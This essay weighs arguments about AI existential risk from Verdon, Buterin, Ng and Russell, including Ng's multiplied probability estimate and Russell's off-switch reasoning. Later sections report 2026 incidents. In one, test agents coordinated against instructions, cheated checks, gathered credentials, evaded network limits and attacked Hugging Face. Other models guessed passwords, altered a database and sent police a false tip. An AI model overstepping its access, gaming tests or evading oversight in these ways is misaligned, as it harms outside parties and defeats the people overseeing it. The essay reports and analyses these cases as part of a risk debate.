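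Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that natural selection will favour AIs over humans, and Fridman put this to Verdon. Verdon replied that people do the selecting by continuing to run the AIs they find useful, much as they turned wolves into dogs. He also doubted that AI alone would outcompete humans working with AI. The comparison with dogs works as long as people decide which AIs get copied, but they might lose that control. Breeders also select only for what they can see, and training has sometimes rewarded AI systems for cheating.

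### Spreading power among many AIs

Verdon worries most about a small group of companies and officials having a monopoly on AI. He called this "one of the biggest existential risks" and wants open-source systems to stay close behind the leading ones, so that no one can dominate. He also thinks a single giant AI would run the world badly, because even an AI chief executive would be overwhelmed by 10,000 direct reports. Large organisations have layers for the same reason.

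His favourite analogy comes from quantum computing, where engineers spread information across many parts so that it survives damage to any one part. The July 2026 incident with Mythos 5 gives him some support, since independent people caught a failure that the testers had missed.

But spreading information out protects it best when faults are independent. If many AI systems share a flaw, as some Anthropic and OpenAI models did in AISI's simulated exercises, having more of them doesn't help much. A balance of power among AI systems could also leave people with little control over any of them.

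### Does physics give us a reason to help?

Even if the universe favoured growth, it wouldn't follow that people should. A reader made this point in a comment on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but won't, because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Verdon compared thermodynamics to gravity, saying that you have to obey it whether or not you believe in it. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that someone thrown out of an aeroplane doesn't get to decide whether to fall. But if acceleration were inevitable in that way, it wouldn't need a movement, and if people can choose to slow down, Verdon has to explain why they shouldn't.

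His answer is that those who refuse to grow will "get left behind" by those who do grow. This is a serious argument, because a country that gives up a powerful technology may well end up at the mercy of one that keeps it. But it is an argument about rivalry, and the thermodynamics adds nothing to it. It also gives people a reason to join the race only if they can expect to benefit, and the notes leave open whether humans will.

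Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a variant called d/acc. It accepts acceleration but favours defensive technology, such as tools that protect people from diseases or cyberattacks. Verdon described it to Fridman as a middle ground between e/acc and AI safety. He said the best balance is always somewhere in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because the other side had been winning.

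D/acc avoids the problem with gravity because it assumes that people can choose which technologies to speed up. But a tool that finds security holes is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it can be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. Markets may also spend too little on defence, because a company that stops an epidemic protects millions of people who never paid it. Public funding could fix that, but it would mean trusting the kind of officials Verdon wants to keep out.

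### Can competition correct the danger?

Verdon told Fridman that "the market will exhibit caution". He argued that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable systems and developers will make safer ones. He expects independent auditors to appear because buyers will want proof. He objected to a proposal that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, which he called arbitrary.

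This works best when the customer is the one harmed. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that loses its money. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted wasn't a customer of anyone involved, and would have had to rely on the courts. Liability can cover harm to outsiders if they can prove who caused it and the company can afford to pay, but it cannot compensate anyone for extinction. A company that could go bankrupt also has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its value or a thousand times.

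Two decisions by Anthropic give some idea of how competition affects caution. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause, which applied under certain conditions whatever its rivals did. The Next Web reported in November that critics who called Anthropic unsafe had cited this decision. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

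Accelerationists can point out that no law forced Anthropic to wait, and that it chose to delay six weeks for safety despite fierce competition. They can also cite the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If a six-week delay at a leading company achieves so little, slowing down may not be worthwhile.

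People who want regulation can use the same estimate to argue that one company's restraint is nearly useless while its competitors carry on, so any real slowdown has to bind all of them. They can add that a promise to pause should hold even when it becomes inconvenient, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise. Amodei doesn't seem to think the market is enough, since he announced the delay in an essay that also called for legislation.

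The delay is weak evidence for Verdon's theory. He predicts that customers will punish unsafe developers, but Amodei didn't say that customers had asked for the delay. Better evidence would be Anthropic losing business to safer competitors after the July incident, or insurers charging more to cover models that break out of their tests.

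## Ng's argument that dangerous autonomy is far off

Unlike Verdon and Andreessen, Andrew Ng argues from what AI systems can and can't yet do. In 2015 he accepted that a dangerous AI might appear in hundreds or thousands of years, but he thought that was too remote to work on and that lost jobs were the bigger worry.

### The Mars comparison from 2015 to 2017

Ng first compared evil AI to overpopulation on Mars in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Mars might be crowded and polluted centuries from now, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". As evidence, he said that computers had "read" nearly all the texts that existed in both English and Chinese, yet translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of them. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. When the interviewer asked about the next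 40 years, he didn't give a date.

Ng made the comparison again in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* (2016), writing, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" This time his reason was a shortage of data. He said almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs examples that people have labelled. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said nobody could predict when it would come. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to committees looking into the danger but didn't want to be on one.

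By 2017 he was also arguing that there was "no clear path to how AI can become sentient", according to Lynch (2017). This reason matters least, because the case for loss of control doesn't depend on sentience.

Ng's 2016 reason is out of date, because the breakthrough came within a few years. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text. Ng was right that supervised learning had limits and that nobody could predict when they would be overcome. But that same uncertainty means nobody can be confident that a breakthrough is centuries away.

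The Mars comparison combines three claims: the danger is distant, work on it now is unproductive, and there will be time to deal with it later. Readers on the forum LessWrong separated these claims in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI). One thought Ng had a point about productive work, even for someone who had looked into the problem. According to a summary in the same discussion, the early AI safety institute MIRI held that people shouldn't assume they had enough time, because the date was uncertain. MIRI didn't claim that the danger was close.

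### Russell's reply

In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) changed Ng's comparison, saying it was as if we were spending billions on moving humanity to Mars "with no plan for what to breathe". Ng's version is funny because nobody is about to send billions of people to Mars. But Russell pointed out two years later, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that companies were already spending heavily to make AI more capable.

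He also questioned whether waiting would leave enough time to prepare. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he asked, would we wait until 2068 to start work? The comparison doesn't refute Ng if the danger is centuries away, since few remedies take that long to build. Engineers would also know the asteroid's course, whereas someone designing controls for an AI that nobody has invented might design the wrong ones.

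Some early work was possible, though. Russell's slides describe how a robot with a fixed objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. He and his colleagues proposed leaving the robot unsure of what its owner wants. In a made-up example, the robot might be considering an action with a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth -10.

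- If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it lets an owner who knows the answer decide, the good action goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

A robot that wants what is good for its owner therefore does best by leaving the switch alone. The advantage of doing so shrinks if the owner makes mistakes, and disappears if the robot is certain of what the owner wants. Developers don't build today's agents this way, so Ng could fairly say that the result is far from a working remedy. But Russell and his colleagues made progress on the question without needing to know what the AI of 2026 would look like.

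Russell (2023) told a US Senate forum in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* that it was far better to prepare early, with time to spare, than to prepare too late. That is a strong argument for research, whose expense is small compared with the harm it might prevent. It supports halting AI development less strongly, because a halt would mean giving up much more if the danger turned out to be centuries away.

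### One chance in ten million

In December 2023, Ng gave a numerical estimate of the risk of AI "taking over" and causing human extinction within 100 years. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he split one scenario into three steps and guessed the probability of each.

| What has to happen | Ng's estimate | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI system picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 1 in 1,000 | Advanced systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm |
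| Other leading AI systems fail to identify and stop it | Under 1 in 100 | Companies, universities and others are getting better at spotting AI risks |
| It gains the ability to kill everyone | Under 1 in 100 | Safeguards protect the means, such as nuclear weapons |

Multiplying these gives one in 10 million. At that rate, he says, we would expect AI to wipe us out in about a billion years. He calls the calculation a hypothetical illustration of a method and admits some of its assumptions are debatable, but he believes the risk is "vanishingly small".

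The method is useful because anyone who disagrees can point to the step they dispute. Ng's third step is the hardest to dismiss, because killing every human would be extremely difficult. But people could survive a lasting loss of control, so that step doesn't make such a loss less likely.

His first step is the weakest, because it covers every leading AI system for a century but the reason he gives concerns the systems of 2023. Multiplying the figures also works only if each one is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. If one leading system went wrong because of how its developers trained it, others trained in similar ways might go wrong too. Changing the first two guesses to 10% and 50% and keeping the third makes the answer one in 2,000, which is 5,000 times higher. Those figures are no better founded than Ng's, but they show how much the result depends on the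 guesses. His total also covers only one scenario, and the full risk would include the others.

Ng also told the senators that some large companies hype fear to win rules, such as licensing, that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He says non-profits do it to raise money and individuals do it for speaking fees, though he accepts that some people's worries are sincere. He wants governments to regulate applications, such as medical devices, and leave the underlying technology alone, much as they regulate cars and blenders but not electric motors. He also asked Congress to fund agencies to work out realistic disaster scenarios and how likely each one is.

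### Coxon, Hubinger and a number a million times higher

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

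That is about a million times Ng's figure, and it covers a decade rather than a century. If Ng's risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be one in 100 million per decade, making the other estimate ten million times higher. Slightly different readings of the same data can hardly explain such a large gap between two experts.

Hubinger's 10% estimate rests on his judgment. He said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was "not clearly on track" to get one. That is a good reason to worry, especially since his job is to find that plan, but it doesn't explain why the risk should be 10% rather than 1% or 50%. Semafor reported that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC 10% seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". His support makes the number harder to dismiss as eccentric, but experts who know the same arguments can share the same mistakes.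 Ng told the Senate that averaging people's opinions was a poor way to measure the risk. He has a point, but his own three guesses are opinions too.

Semafor also quoted Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected gradual progress and a good outcome. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team to reduce that risk.

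Ng responded on Bloomberg TV on 17 September, calling existential risk "much more science fiction than science". He said the industry had stoked such fears earlier in the AI boom to get publicity and shape regulation, and was doing so again. Constantin writes that her outlet's reporting on the wave of posts after Coxon's found imitation rather than coordination. Coxon's departure also fits Ng's account poorly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. This suggests he was sincere, but doesn't show that he was right.

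Whatever the motives, the fear had spread. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll from that week by Blue Rose Research, in which 64% of about 2,300 respondents thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. A technology policy group has criticised Blue Rose's AI polls for leading questions. Ng had warned the Senate that fear of extinction is itself harmful because it puts students off the field and distracts politicians from risky products.

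### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer before the September warnings, agents repeatedly escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI was testing unreleased models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a secret code. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These counts come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). Redwood Research, which worked with METR on the investigation, notes that almost all the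 data covered a single week.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's explanation of the attack. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with each other. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible. Most had already obtained the right code by cheating, but they had read that ExploitGym also checks how an agent found it, so they kept hacking to get past that check. The attack didn't improve their scores because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

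Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access that might help the group. The case for loss of control predicts instrumental goals like these. One agent stopped taking part on the grounds that it shouldn't harm real systems outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued. Others refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

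People were slow to understand what was happening. The first message between agents dates from 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. The staff who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what that team had seen. Their repairs happened to wipe the agents' message board, but by 8 July the agents had built another. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to the agents, and the company then quarantined the model mainly responsible. This counts as loss of control, though it was contained, because people could stop the agents once they understood.

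The incident undermines the reasons Ng gave for two of the three numbers in his Senate estimate. He thought a leading system was unlikely to go badly wrong because such systems already knew that people wanted them to obey the law. Many of these agents knew this and broke in anyway. His second step relied on other AI systems to raise the alarm or intervene. The refusals give that some support, but agents running on a second OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in and accounted for about 5% of the activity, by Redwood Research's estimate. None of this makes extinction likely, and no agent picked a goal that involved killing anyone.

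Other companies had trouble too. The Batch's *Halloween 2026* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini models got into three companies' systems by guessing or finding passwords, although Google says they stopped each time before finishing. A Meta model changed a real website's database. While performing example tasks on random webpages, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police site a false tip about an unsolved murder. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI agents had left around 18,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers, sharing answers and ways around the company's network restrictions.

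### Better engineering instead of a pause

The Batch is the newsletter of Ng's teaching company, DeepLearning.AI. In his signed opening letter to its Halloween issue, Ng says that AI has given the field "real problems to solve" and that fear-mongering has long been a way to win publicity or influence investors and politicians. The article about the agents has no byline, so its conclusions may not be exactly his.

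The article argues that the agents had one narrow goal, to pass a test, and weren't conspiring against humanity. Hugging Face used AI to analyse 17,600 of their actions and traced most of them to faulty test setups and monitoring. The article recommends better-isolated tests, passwords that expire quickly and systems that detect suspicious activity. It concludes that the answer is better software engineering and safety practices, "especially for models still in testing", rather than a pause in AI development.

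OpenAI's findings give this argument considerable support. When OpenAI repeated the exercises with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in normal use, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That system already covered much of OpenAI's other work, but the company had not switched it on for these tests.

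A hundredfold improvement still leaves many attacks if there are enough agent runs. Suppose safeguards cut the rate of attacks from one run in ten to one in 1,000. A million runs would still produce 1,000 attacks. Monitoring also depends on models' reasoning staying readable and reasonably honest, and the AISI replays of Mythos 5 cast some doubt on that.

The same article contains the best evidence against a purely technical reading. It says the agents that broke into Hugging Face recognised the intrusion as "out of bounds and unethical" and went ahead anyway. Fixing a faulty test removes one incentive to cheat, but it doesn't teach an agent to stop when it knows it should. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The article accepts part of this, since it says developers must train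 agents to stop when they can't finish a task within the rules, but The Batch calls this alignment work engineering.

OpenAI both strengthened its security and paused some training. In late August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, was still on hold. Ng's supporters could reply that pausing training to fix a problem is ordinary engineering, unlike a pause across the industry. But OpenAI admitted that the delays were costly.

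The break-in also exposes a gap in Ng's advice to regulate applications and leave the technology alone. In his Senate statement, a model that a company is still testing in its data centre counts as technology. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack, so rules for finished products would not have applied in time to prevent it.

### From distant to fixable

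Calling a danger fixable, rather than distant, implies that someone should be fixing it instead of leaving it for later. The Batch now recommends training agents to stop and catching them when they don't, which is work that Ng once considered unproductive. He can still maintain that extinction is remote while engineers deal with smaller failures. But showing that a danger is fixable requires different evidence, namely that the fixes keep working as models improve and that companies use them. OpenAI, for example, had the right monitor and an early warning but did not act on either in time.

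Ng still sounds confident that dangerous autonomy is far off. At a conference in August 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed the break-in, he acknowledged the risk of cyberattacks but rejected the story that AI is becoming "a separate species that could take over the world". *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that he also said people have a huge store of context from their lives and work, and that he saw no plausible path for AI to close that gap "for many decades". He may be right about context, but an agent can break into a company without understanding its business as well as the owner does.

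Other forecasters expect broad human-level ability much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious in Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026). His median estimate for full automation was 2040, though he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

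These forecasts are about ability, not loss of control, and Legg and Erdil define their milestones differently. Either forecast could be badly wrong. But even Erdil's median falls only 25 years after Ng first compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars. If reliable ways to control such systems took 15 years to develop, work started now would finish in 2041, and on Erdil's estimate there would be at least an even chance that this was too late.
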